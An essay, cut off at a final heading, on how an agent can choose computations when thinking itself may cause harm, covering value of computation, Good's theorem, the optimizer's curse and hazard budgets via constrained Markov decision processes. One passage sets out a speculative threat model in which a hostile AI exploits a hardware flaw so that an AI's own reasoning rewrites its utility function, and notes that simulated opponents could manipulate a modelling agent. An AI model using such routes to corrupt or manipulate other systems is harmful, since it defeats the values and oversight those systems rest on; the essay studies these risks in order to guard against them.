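# Choosing computations under hazard budgets and worst-case bounds

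## Choosing what to think about when thinking can do harm

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. A chess program cannot examine every line of play, so it has to pick which ones to examine. A diagnostic program has to choose between refining its estimate of a patient's condition and recommending a treatment now. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science treat such choices as decision problems. A computation, or line of thought, is any internal step or series of steps that an agent can run before it acts. It may lead to a better decision, but it uses resources, usually time. The standard advice is to run the computation whose expected benefit most outweighs the resources it uses, and to stop once no computation is worth those resources.

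This advice assumes that computing only uses up resources and changes the agent's beliefs. But a computation might also corrupt the agent's reasoning, expose the agent to manipulation, or be wrong to run whatever its result. The hazard of a computation is the probability that running it causes a serious, irreversible harm, and an agent's hazard model is its estimate of the hazard of each computation. Those estimates may be rough or wrong, which makes it hard to say how an agent should choose what to compute.

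Several fields have rules for choosing under a limit on risk, including constrained Markov decision processes, safe exploration, robust optimisation and statistical risk control. Most of the established results concern physical actions or statistical predictions, and some of the guarantees may not hold when the rules are extended to hazardous thought.

### The value of a computation

The idea of using decision theory to choose computations dates from the 1960s. Hay, Russell and colleagues (*Selecting Computations*, 2014) credit Matheson with noting in 1968 that an agent can rank computations by how much they should improve its decision. That same year, I. J. Good independently proposed the idea for chess programs. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formulated the choice of computations as a sequential problem, with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal,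 and used this approach to control search in the board game Othello.

Their central quantity is the value of computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define it, following Russell and Wefald, for a computation *c* and a state of belief *b*. It is the expected improvement in the decision from running *c* and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. A simpler version assumes that *c* will be the last computation before the agent acts:

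VOC₁(*c*, *b*) = E[U(*b′*)] − U(*b*) − cost(*c*)

Here U(*b*) is the expected utility of the best act available to an agent with beliefs *b*, and *b′* is the beliefs the agent will hold after seeing the result of *c*. The agent does not yet know that result, so it averages over the possible results. Decision theorists call the one-step version myopic.

The full version models the whole sequence of choices as a metalevel Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, each action yields a reward and moves the process, with some randomness, from one state to another. In the metalevel process, the states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations plus the option to stop. Each computation carries a small penalty, or negative reward. Stopping ends the process and yields U(*b*), the value of acting on the current beliefs *b*. Hay and colleagues prove that the value of any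 policy is the expected utility of the act finally chosen minus the penalty per computation times the expected number of computations.

Callaway and colleagues study a small task in which an agent must predict which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a stock will rise or fall. The agent gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before predicting, it can draw samples. Each sample favours the first outcome with an unknown probability θ, which is also the probability that the first outcome will occur. Suppose that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and that each sample reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01.

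If the agent predicts immediately, it has a 1/2 chance of being right, so the prediction has an expected value of 0. One sample raises the probability of the outcome it favours to 2/3, which makes the prediction worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The first sample is worth about 0.323 after subtracting the penalty for taking it, so the agent should think before predicting.

With probability 2/3, the second sample agrees with the first, and the prediction becomes worth 1/2. With probability 1/3, it disagrees, and the prediction is no better than a coin toss, worth 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is what the agent already had. Taken alone, the second sample therefore loses 0.01, and the myopic rule stops after the first. But the agent could plan to take a third sample whenever the second disagrees. Two samples against one make the prediction worth 1/5, so the plan yields 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 =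 0.4. This is about 0.067 more than stopping after the first sample, for an average extra cost of about 0.013.

So the myopic rule tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends a computation, the optimal policy also computes, but the optimal policy sometimes computes when the myopic rule would stop. On the prediction task, Callaway and colleagues trained a rule to weigh the myopic value against the value of perfect information. It did 20.3% better on average than the myopic rule, across the penalties per sample at which more than one sample was worth taking.

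Hay and colleagues also show that an optimal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. This bound holds only on average. In one of their examples, the optimal policy keeps sampling as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. This can continue for any length of time, though the probability falls exponentially with the length. If each sample also carried a small hazard, a policy that was optimal for cost alone would not limit the hazard accumulated in a single run. Their formalism can limit the number or total cost of computations by including the amount already used in the state, but the cost they have in mind is computing effort.

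Delay is the other familiar harm, and it can be grave. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, splits the value of computing into the value of the resulting decision and the drawbacks of the inference itself, chiefly waiting. He also counts a physician's failure to understand the machine's reasons among those drawbacks. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, apply this division to a program that must advise on mechanical ventilation for a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A needless ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia, but if her lungs are failing, each moment of further inference brings her closer to cardiac arrest.

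Thinking can thus be deadly even in the standard theory, but only because it takes time, and spending that time on anything else would harm the patient equally. A hazardous computation, by contrast, is dangerous because of its content, so running it on a faster computer does not make it safer.

### Good's theorem and what a hazard does to it

According to a well-known theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Good published a short proof in 1967, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the statistician L. J. Savage with the result as well.

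Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, lays out the proof in a few lines. Let the evidence have possible results *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. An agent that decides now must choose one act for all of them, and gets

max over acts *a* of Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) EU(*a* | *e*ₖ).

An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result, and expects

Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) × max over acts *a* of EU(*a* | *e*ₖ).

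The first quantity is the maximum of an average, and the second is the average of the maxima. The second is never smaller, because an agent that looks first can always ignore what it saw and choose the same act it would have chosen without looking. In the prediction task with free samples, the first sample raises the expected value from 0 to 1/3, while the second sample, taken alone, leaves it unchanged. Since Hay and colleagues model a computation as a random quantity whose value the agent learns, the theorem also applies to free computations in their framework.

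Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* names two conditions that a "free" observation must meet. The agent must not have to spend money or time or give up any opportunity to make it. Making it must also not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends, though it may change the agent's beliefs about such events. Schwarz adds that the agent must still conditionalise and maximise expected utility after it has learned.

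A computation that harms someone violates the first requirement. The metalevel decision process has a stronger version of this requirement, since Callaway and colleagues stipulate that computations "have no external effects", so the only thing to subtract from their value is the resources used to run them. When a computation can cause harm outside the agent's beliefs, the average of the maxima measures only the informational part of its value. That part is still never negative, but subtracting the harm can make the total negative.

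A computation that corrupts the agent breaks another step of the proof. If a line of thought changes what the agent wants, the agent will then pick the act that is best by its new standard, which may be terrible by the old one. The maximum inside the sum no longer describes what the agent will do, and its earlier self cannot count on being able to ignore a bad result. This is worse than a harmful side effect, because a corrupted agent may do more harm the better it is at pursuing its aims.

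The theorem has problems even without such hazards. Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first learn, for free, who the villain is. Learning this would spoil the novel, so a sensible reader declines. In another case, a reliable predictor has filled a white box and a black box according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of the window. If she expected a look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing; otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. Someone who thinks the two predictions equally likely expects $1 from taking the white box without looking. Looking would convince them that the predictor had foreseen it, so they would take the black box, which they currently value at 50 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about.) Both cases are harmless, but they have features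 that matter for hazards. In the first, knowing destroys value, and in the second, someone else has set up the situation based on a prediction of whether the agent will look.

Ahmed and Salow's counterexample uses an unmarked clock and an agent with imperfect access to its own evidence. The clock's hand can point in 60 directions, and a glance fixes its position only to within one place on either side. One bet pays a dollar if the position is odd, another pays a dollar if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Without a glance, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. A glance leads the agent to buy the losing bet at every other position too. The agent cannot correct for this because it does not know exactly what the glance told it. Not everyone accepts this description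 of the evidence. If it is right, an agent with poor insight into its own reasoning could have grounds to refuse to think even when thinking uses no resources, as could an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of priors.

### How a thought could be dangerous

A thought experiment about an AI called Coral shows how a computation can do harm. Coral shares human values and chooses actions by expected utility. It cannot consider every implication of every action, so its rule of thumb is to think first about whatever is most likely to change which action looks best. Coral considers the possibility of a hostile AI that knows of a flaw in Coral's hardware. Working out whether some statement S is true would set off a sequence of computations that exploits the flaw and rewrites Coral's utility function. The hostile AI adopts the policy of cooperating with Coral if and only if S is true. This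 makes the truth of S highly relevant to Coral's decision, so Coral follows its rule of thumb, considers S first, and runs the harmful computation. The hostile AI need not exist, as long as Coral takes the possibility seriously.

This kind of hazard is worse than one that arises by chance, because an adversary deliberately makes dangerous computations look more valuable than safe ones. An agent that ranks computations by their apparent value will then seek out the dangerous ones. In most problems, there is no reason for dangerous computations to look more valuable.

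Coral would presumably be safe if it first asked what thinking about S would lead to, but it cannot check every thought this way, because checking is also thinking, and Coral would again have to choose which consequences to consider. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) formally describes a similar problem in which thinking uses up time rather than causing harm. An agent that must divide its time between planning and reasoning about planning faces another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Some choices of what to think about will therefore rest on habit or heuristics, unless the agent's designers forbid whole topics in advance. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn which thoughts to avoid, since a single one may be enough to do the harm.

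A related danger arises when an agent tries to predict a hostile opponent by running a detailed model of it. A model good enough to reproduce the opponent's plans would also produce whatever message the opponent would choose to influence whoever runs the model. If the agent acts on that output or isolates the model badly, the simulated opponent can manipulate the agent.

An agent's thinking could also create a mind that can suffer. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person has experiences, then an agent that simulates someone in pain, only to predict what that person would do, has caused pain. Nothing it does with the result undoes this. The harm occurs even if the agent reasons perfectly and the simulation improves its decision.

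All of these hazards are speculative. Coral's misfortune requires a flaw that its own thoughts can trigger, an adversary able to predict those thoughts, and a selection rule that does not account for the danger. The simulated opponent requires a model far more faithful than most predictions need. Whether a simulation could suffer depends on whether the right computation is enough for experience, and philosophers disagree about that. Because no observed frequencies exist for any of these hazards, any probability an agent assigned to them would be a guess and should have a wide range.

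By contrast, ordinary harm to the answer is well documented in language models that reason at length before replying. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that such models often reach the correct answer, continue generating, and then abandon it, more often through logical drift or a reinterpretation of an image than through bad arithmetic. Shorter reasoning did not reduce these reversals. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows that detecting the harm requires comparing the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the final answer will be. For example, two chains of reasoning might each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Further thought would then lower the first chain's chance of being right by 25 points and raise the second's by the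 same amount. A forecast of final correctness alone cannot distinguish them, because it is 50% for both.

Good's theorem applies to ideal Bayesian agents, which these models are not, so the findings do not contradict it. They are evidence that extra computation can leave a real reasoner worse off, even without an adversary. They are weak evidence about hazard in the sense used here, because a wrong answer is usually neither grave nor irreversible.

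### Existing work on risk in metareasoning

A budget for hazardous thoughts would combine two well-developed ideas, the value of computation and a constraint on risk. A few searches of arXiv and the web found no published rule that does exactly this, but they were too few to rule one out. Several published rules are similar enough that any claim of novelty should be modest.

Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) perhaps come closest to this problem in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*. Their agent may begin to carry out a plan before it has finished planning. Starting early gives it more time to think, but an early action may be wrong and impossible to reverse. They formalise this trade-off as a metareasoning problem, show that the general problem is intractable, and find special cases that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Irreversible harm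 is therefore already part of metareasoning, but in their model it comes from acting too soon, and thinking more before acting would be the safe choice if time allowed.

The same is true of recent methods that give statistical guarantees about when a language model stops reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) notes that any early stop risks an error, and converts a risk level chosen by the user into a stopping rule. The baseline in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) is a fixed length of reasoning that meets a certified risk target. Both limit the risk from thinking too little. A hazard constraint would instead limit the risk from running particular thoughts at all, but the same mathematics might apply.

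Other work on language models considers only ordinary costs. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and continues a line of reasoning only while its expected benefit outweighs its cost. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) finds that earlier work on allocating such reasoning weighs accuracy against tokens and elapsed time. The older literature does consider risk, and *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* cites a method for "risk-sensitive metadeliberation". But limits on harm that the computation itself causes seem to be uncommon.

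### An invented example

The rules for choosing computations under a hazard are easiest to compare on one small problem, with invented numbers. An agent can stop at once, which is worth 0, or first run any of three computations, A, B and C. A serious harm subtracts 5,000, which is 500 times the gain from the most useful computation.

| Computation | Gain | Estimated hazard | Plausible range of hazard |
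|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| B | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 to 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.0004 |

The gain is the value of computation in the usual sense, after subtracting the resources used to run it but before accounting for harm. A has the largest gain and the largest hazard, and its true hazard might be ten times the estimate. B has a moderate gain, and the agent knows its hazard to within a factor of two. C has little gain and looks perfectly safe, but the agent cannot rule out a small hazard.

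For simplicity, we assume that gains add, so A and B together bring 14. Real computations often interact, as in the prediction task, where the second sample was worthless alone but valuable as a step towards a third.

Hazards can be added too, but the sum is an upper bound: the probability that at least one of several harms occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the harms are independent. The bound is tight for numbers this small. If the harms from A and B were independent, the exact probability of at least one would be 0.0010999, against a sum of 0.0011. The bound is valid only if each listed hazard holds whatever else the agent has run. If A could damage the agent in a way that made B more dangerous, the listed hazard for B would be too low.

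Some rules also impose a hazard budget, a fixed limit on the total hazard the agent may incur over a stated period. These rules all use a budget of 0.0005 for the whole deliberation.

An agent that ignored hazard would run all three computations and gain 15 in total. By its own estimates, the summed hazard would be 0.0011, more than twice the budget. Over the plausible ranges, the sum runs from 0.00055 to 0.0106, so it exceeds the budget even at the low end. Computation A accounts for about 95% of the width of that range.

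## Counting hazard as a cost in the expected value

The simplest way to take hazard into account is to treat it as one more cost. The agent multiplies each computation's hazard by the size of the loss, subtracts the result from the gain, and runs every computation whose value is still positive:

net value(*c*) = gain(*c*) − hazard(*c*) × loss

With a loss of 5,000, the estimated hazards reduce the expected value of A by 5 and of B by 0.5, and leave C unchanged. The three computations are then worth 5, 3.5 and 1, so the agent runs them all, for a total expected value of 9.5. It would make the same choice if it ignored hazard.

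If A's true hazard is 0.01, the top of its plausible range, running A alone is worth 10 − 50 = −40, and running all three loses 35.5 on average. Dividing a computation's gain by the loss gives its break-even hazard. If the computation's hazard is higher than that, the agent should not run it.

| Computation | Net value at the estimated hazard | Break-even hazard | Net value at the top of the plausible range |
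|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.002 | −40 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.0008 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0.0002 | −1 |

Only B is worth running at every hazard in its plausible range. The agent can account for the range only by averaging over it, because net value falls linearly as hazard rises. Suppose that A's hazard is either 0.0005 or 0.01. The estimate of 0.001 is the correct average only if the higher figure has a probability of about 5%, and A is not worth running if that probability is above about 16%. So the decision depends on a probability that the agent likely has no good way to estimate.

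### One currency for every cost

Published metareasoning systems already combine very different costs in this way. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes an agent in a Markov decision process that, at each step, either takes the action its current plan recommends or idles while it improves the plan. The state of the process includes both the world and the planning algorithm's internal state. One cost function covers thinking and acting, so both costs are in the same units. The value of computation is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of thinking first, and the agent thinks when this is positive. Some other planners maximise reward within a time limit, so they need no exchange rate between time and reward.

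The paper's motivating example is a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. If the rover stops planning early, it may act on a poor plan, but if it keeps planning, it uses power and the storm may damage it before it takes any precaution. A probe landing on a comet has a similar problem, since more deliberation makes the landing safer until the comet moves out of range.

Including hazard in the expected value handles such cases well, because a harm counts equally whether it comes from thinking or from stopping. The three-computation example assumes, for simplicity, that stopping is safe. If stopping at once carried a hazard of 0.001 and running C halved it, C would be worth 1 + 0.0005 × 5,000 = 3.5 instead of 1. A limit that counted only the hazards of computations would leave out this benefit.

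The hazard term has a precedent. For the patient struggling to breathe, Horvitz and colleagues suggest modelling the harm of delay with the probability of cardiac arrest as a function of how long treatment is delayed, and including that probability in the utility calculation. Extending their model to thoughts that are dangerous because of their content requires a hazard estimate for each thought instead of for each minute.

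Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, describe two common ways to include cost in the formula. One subtracts a cost from the quality of the result, and the other multiplies the quality by a discount factor that shrinks with time. A discount can reduce a gain to zero but cannot make it negative, so it suits an answer that arrives too late to be useful. When a computation leaves the agent far worse off than if it had never started, the cost has to be subtracted.

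Errors in the estimates can do damage even when the formula is right. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* tested its method on a grid where wind carries the agent along while it thinks, mostly away from its goal. The best policy was to think very little, and a fixed schedule of one to three thinking steps at the start was close to optimal. The metareasoning agent did well in many runs, but noise in its estimates sometimes led it to think for longer. It then drifted to places it could hardly return from, which raised its average cost. It did much better on a second grid, where an extra row of helpful winds let it recover from such mistakes, but an agent can't recover in this way from a mistake that causes irreversible harm.

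The paper's theoretical results also assume that the agent knows in advance how its planning algorithm will progress. Without that knowledge, the agent has to learn from experience, and it could suffer the harm if the computation is hazardous. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) relaxes a related assumption, that the agent knows how its environment behaves and what rewards it offers. It proposes a framework for metareasoning without that knowledge and finds approximate solutions for simple tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success. The agent can learn from its mistakes in such tasks because no single mistake is ruinous.

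### Training language models to weigh the cost of thought

Researchers have also trained language models to make this trade-off. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, reward a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, according to its usefulness minus its cost:

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

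The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's own probability of giving the correct answer. The last term penalizes each token (a small unit of text) that the model generates. For each question, the model writes four chains of thought. The method discards those that score below the average for that question and trains the original model on the rest. The experiments repeated this for five rounds, using questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

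De Sabbata and colleagues compared the method with STaR, an earlier procedure that trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, whatever its length. With the method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 50.1% accuracy using 171 tokens of reasoning, compared with 47.4% using 223 tokens with STaR. A version with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.5% using 146 tokens, compared with 61.9% using 215. The method used 23% fewer tokens on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger one. The models also learned to shorten their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. Both models are small and old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

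The choice of γ shows how loosely a single currency can be set. De Sabbata and colleagues used 0.1 because it brought costs and benefits to a similar scale, and they found that small changes made little difference. That is a reasonable way to save tokens. A price for irreversible harm would need a better justification, because doubling the loss in the three-computation example reduces A's net value from 5 to zero. (A limit on total hazard also implies a price, but one that follows from the limit.)

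Later work also focused on resources. In 2025, *BudgetThinker* trained models to reason within a token budget by inserting markers that show how much of it remains. The same year, *Learning When to Plan* trained agents to decide when planning was worth the computation, and these agents outperformed those that always planned and those that never did. None of these methods penalizes dangerous content, and neither does MetaCtrl, from 2026. The 2024 reward gives the same score to two chains of equal length that help equally with the answer, even if one contains a dangerous thought. A hazard term could lower the dangerous chain's score, but the model has to write a chain before anyone can score it, so any harm from running it would already have happened in training.

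### Picking the computations that look safest

Even if an agent's estimates are correct on average, the ones it acts on tend to be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this follows from picking the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose that three options are all worth exactly 0 and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so an agent that picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

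The problem shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 paper, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the person picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.07.

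An agent that runs every computation whose estimated net value is positive is still selecting on noisy estimates, even though it doesn't pick a single winner. Suppose it considers 100 computations, each with a gain of 10 and a true hazard of 0.003. Each is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the agent should run none of them. Half of its hazard estimates are 0.001 and half are 0.005, so they are right on average. The agent runs the 50 computations with the low estimates and expects to gain 250 in total, but on average it loses 250. If the harms are independent, the probability of at least one is about 14%, while the agent would calculate 5% from its own estimates.

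A statistician's post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the curse is an overestimate of value and need not mean the decision was bad. If all the options are equally uncertain, the one with the best estimate may still be the best choice. This is less reassuring when the agent can stop without penalty, because an overestimate can then lead the agent to run a computation when it should have run none.

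The post also describes a version of the problem that closely resembles metareasoning. Someone will learn which of several situations they are in and then choose between two acts. If they take the larger estimated value in each situation and average the results, they overestimate the value of the whole plan. The value of a computation is also an average of maxima, so noise can inflate the apparent benefit of thinking as well as hide its hazard. The errors may not be random, and an adversary like Coral's could make them much larger than chance would.

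Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy treats each estimate as evidence and combines it with what is known about similar options. Suppose that computations like A have an average hazard of 0.003, and that the errors in the estimates vary as much as the true hazards do. An estimate of 0.001 should then move halfway towards the average, to 0.002, which brings A's expected value to zero. This works well for oil wells or drug trials, where there are records of similar cases. For hazardous computations, the average of 0.003 would be a guess, though even a rough guess would probably be better than taking the lowest estimates at face value.

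### When the argument for safety is wrong

C's estimated hazard is 0, but someone had to reach that figure by an argument, and the argument could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

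Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

In the three-computation example, suppose that each hazard estimate has a 1% chance of resting on a flawed argument, in which case the hazard is 0.04. This adds about 0.0004 to each hazard and lowers each expected value by about 2. A falls from 5 to about 3 and B from 3.5 to about 1.5, so both are still worth running. C falls from 1 to about −1, so the agent drops it. C looked perfectly safe, but it offers the least benefit for the same chance of a mistake.

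Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate probabilities, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated. But an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction raises it.

Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, over a million times the reported risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied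 partly on the Earth's survival, and observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous, but the original argument did not justify as much certainty as its figure implied.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that the chance of a flawed assessment must account for most of the remaining risk. The weak point of all these calculations is the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, and the 0.04 in the example above is invented. If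 it were below 0.02, C would again be worth running.

Ord and colleagues recommend seeking independent arguments, so that if one fails another may still hold. This is harder for an agent judging the safety of its own thoughts, because its arguments may share a mistake, and if the agent is already corrupt, they may all be worthless. Checks by other people or by separately built systems would be stronger evidence.

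### Tiny chances of vast losses

No argument can reduce the chance of error to zero, which is a problem when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose that the worst outcome of a computation is a loss of 10¹² instead of 5,000. A one in a billion chance of that loss lowers the expected value by 1,000, while A, B and C together gain only 15. If the agent cannot rule out such a chance for any computation, it will never run one.

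Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that by their reasoning, no one should drop a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The same might be true of most ordinary thoughts. But with a loss of 10¹², the probabilities of disaster from running a computation and from stopping it must differ by less than 10⁻¹¹, or the difference will outweigh A's gain of 10, and no one can estimate probabilities that precisely. There is also less reason to expect the risks to cancel when there is a known mechanism for harm, as in Coral's case.

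Capping the loss would keep such outcomes from dominating every decision. With a cap of 5,000, a one in a billion chance adds at most 0.000005 to the expected loss. But the agent would then treat all harms above the cap as equally bad, even if one were millions of times larger than another. That is hard to defend if the larger one is, say, the death of everyone on Earth. Without a cap, the agent's choices depend almost entirely on its least reliable numbers.

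### The case for the rule, and an early repair

A defender of the rule can reply that these are all problems with the inputs. If the average hazards and the loss are correct, and gains and losses add, the total expected value is the sum of the net values. The agent maximizes that sum by running every computation with a positive net value and no others, so any rule that forbids A gives up 5 on average. The agent can also combine estimates with prior knowledge and allow for flawed arguments without abandoning expected value, since both are ordinary uses of probability. The maxmin rule, which chooses by the worst plausible hazard, would reject A even if the estimate of 0.001 were right.

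This defence is correct on its own terms, but it guarantees only an average. If the agent deliberates 1,000 times with a total hazard of 0.0011 each time, it has about a 67% chance of causing at least one serious harm. The rule allows this because the expected gains outweigh the expected harm. Someone who thinks certain harms should be very unlikely whatever the benefits will want a separate limit. The defence also helps little when there is no good evidence about the inputs, as is usual with hazardous thoughts.

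Approximate and Compensate is an early attempt to allow for errors in the model. It is a procedure for agents that must divide limited computing resources between problems. The agent first approximates the performance of its problem-solving methods with standard mathematical models. It then corrects for the risk this approximation introduces by trading off the mean against the variance. The designers can work out the best size for the correction in advance from whatever information they have.

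Variance can matter even when averages are equal. Greenwald and Zilberstein give the example of two routes with the same expected length but different chances of meeting a deadline. The consequences of being late can make one route much better than the other.

The procedure was not designed for hazard, but if applied to it, the correction would subtract λ times the variance that comes from uncertainty about the hazard. Suppose the standard deviation of each hazard is a quarter of the width of its plausible range. The variance in net value is then about 141 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.25 for C. A is not worth running if λ is above about 0.036, while C is worth running until λ reaches 4. Between those values, the agent runs B and C and expects a net value of 4.5. The designers would therefore not need to know λ precisely, which is an advantage over having to know A's hazard.

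Oddly, however, the correction penalises A for the possibility that its hazard is lower than estimated as well as higher. It also depends on the agent knowing how uncertain its hazard estimates are. If C's true hazard is 0.0004, the agent will still run C at most values of λ in that range, and a hazard outside the range the agent considers plausible would not affect the penalty.

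## A budget for total expected hazard

An agent can also limit hazard instead of including it in the value calculation. It then looks for the most useful set of computations whose total hazard is within the limit, so nobody has to decide how much gain would make up for a serious harm.

The standard tool for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in 1999. It gives each action a reward and a second number, here its hazard. The agent maximizes expected total reward while keeping expected total hazard below a fixed limit. Researchers have used these processes for electricity grids, communication networks, robots and finance. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety limits, also builds on them. Applying them to dangerous thoughts is new, but choosing computations is already a Markov decision process, so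 the general results should apply if the agent has a hazard estimate for every computation it might run.

### The metalevel process with a limit

The metalevel decision process needs one addition, a hazard h(*b*, *c*) for running computation *c* with beliefs *b*. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[U(*b*_stop) − Σ cost(*c*)]

subject to E[Σ h(*b*, *c*)] ≤ 0.0005

Here *b*_stop is the agent's set of beliefs when it stops, and both sums run over the computations it performs. The hazard depends on the beliefs because one computation may make a later one more dangerous.

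Both expectations average over the results of the computations and over any random choices the agent makes. Since the probability of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the hazards, a policy that meets the limit also keeps the overall probability of harm at or below 0.0005, as judged before the deliberation starts. (A limit that the agent must still meet after learning something new is stricter.)

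The usual way to solve such a problem is to stop thinking about policies and count visits. Let ρ(*b*, *c*) be the expected number of times that the agent runs *c* while holding beliefs *b*, with stopping counted as one of the options. These numbers form an occupancy measure, and the problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ ρ(*b*, *c*) r(*b*, *c*)

subject to

- Σ over *c* of ρ(*b*, *c*) = μ(*b*) + Σ over *b′*, *c′* of ρ(*b′*, *c′*) T(*b′*, *c′*, *b*), for every *b*
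- Σ ρ(*b*, *c*) h(*b*, *c*) ≤ 0.0005
- ρ(*b*, *c*) ≥ 0

The reward r is U(*b*) for stopping and the negative of the resource cost for running a computation. T(*b′*, *c′*, *b*) is the probability that running *c′* with beliefs *b′* leads to beliefs *b*, and μ(*b*) is 1 for the starting beliefs and 0 for all others. The first constraint makes the agent leave each belief state as often as it enters, and the second is the hazard budget. The program is linear because reward and hazard are both sums over the counts. To recover a policy, the agent divides ρ(*b*, *c*) by the total for *b*, which gives the probability of choosing *c* given beliefs *b*.

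Many published versions of this problem discount later costs. Discounting would be a mistake for irreversible harm, because a dangerous computation would count for less the longer the agent delayed it. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* covers the case without discounting and shows that, under certain conditions, the linear program has the same optimal value as the original problem, and the agent needs only policies whose action probabilities depend solely on its current state.

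The size of the program is a practical difficulty. In the earlier prediction task, an agent that draws up to 50 samples can reach 1,326 states of belief, which a computer handles easily. An agent with beliefs about many things would have far too many states to list.

### Solving the example

In the three-computation example, gains and hazards simply add, so the program needs only the probabilities *x* of running each computation:

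maximise 10*x*_A + 4*x*_B + *x*_C

subject to 0.001*x*_A + 0.0001*x*_B ≤ 0.0005, with each *x* between 0 and 1

The agent should prioritize the computations with the most gain per unit of hazard. It estimates that C has zero hazard, so it always runs C. B gains 4 for a hazard of 0.0001, or 40,000 per unit of hazard, while A gains 10,000 per unit. The agent therefore always runs B too, which leaves a hazard budget of 0.0004. That is enough to run A with probability 0.4, so the expected gain is 1 + 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.

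Without the coin, the agent could not run A, since A's hazard is twice the budget. It would run B and C, gain 5 and leave four fifths of the budget unused.

### Tossing a coin over a dangerous thought

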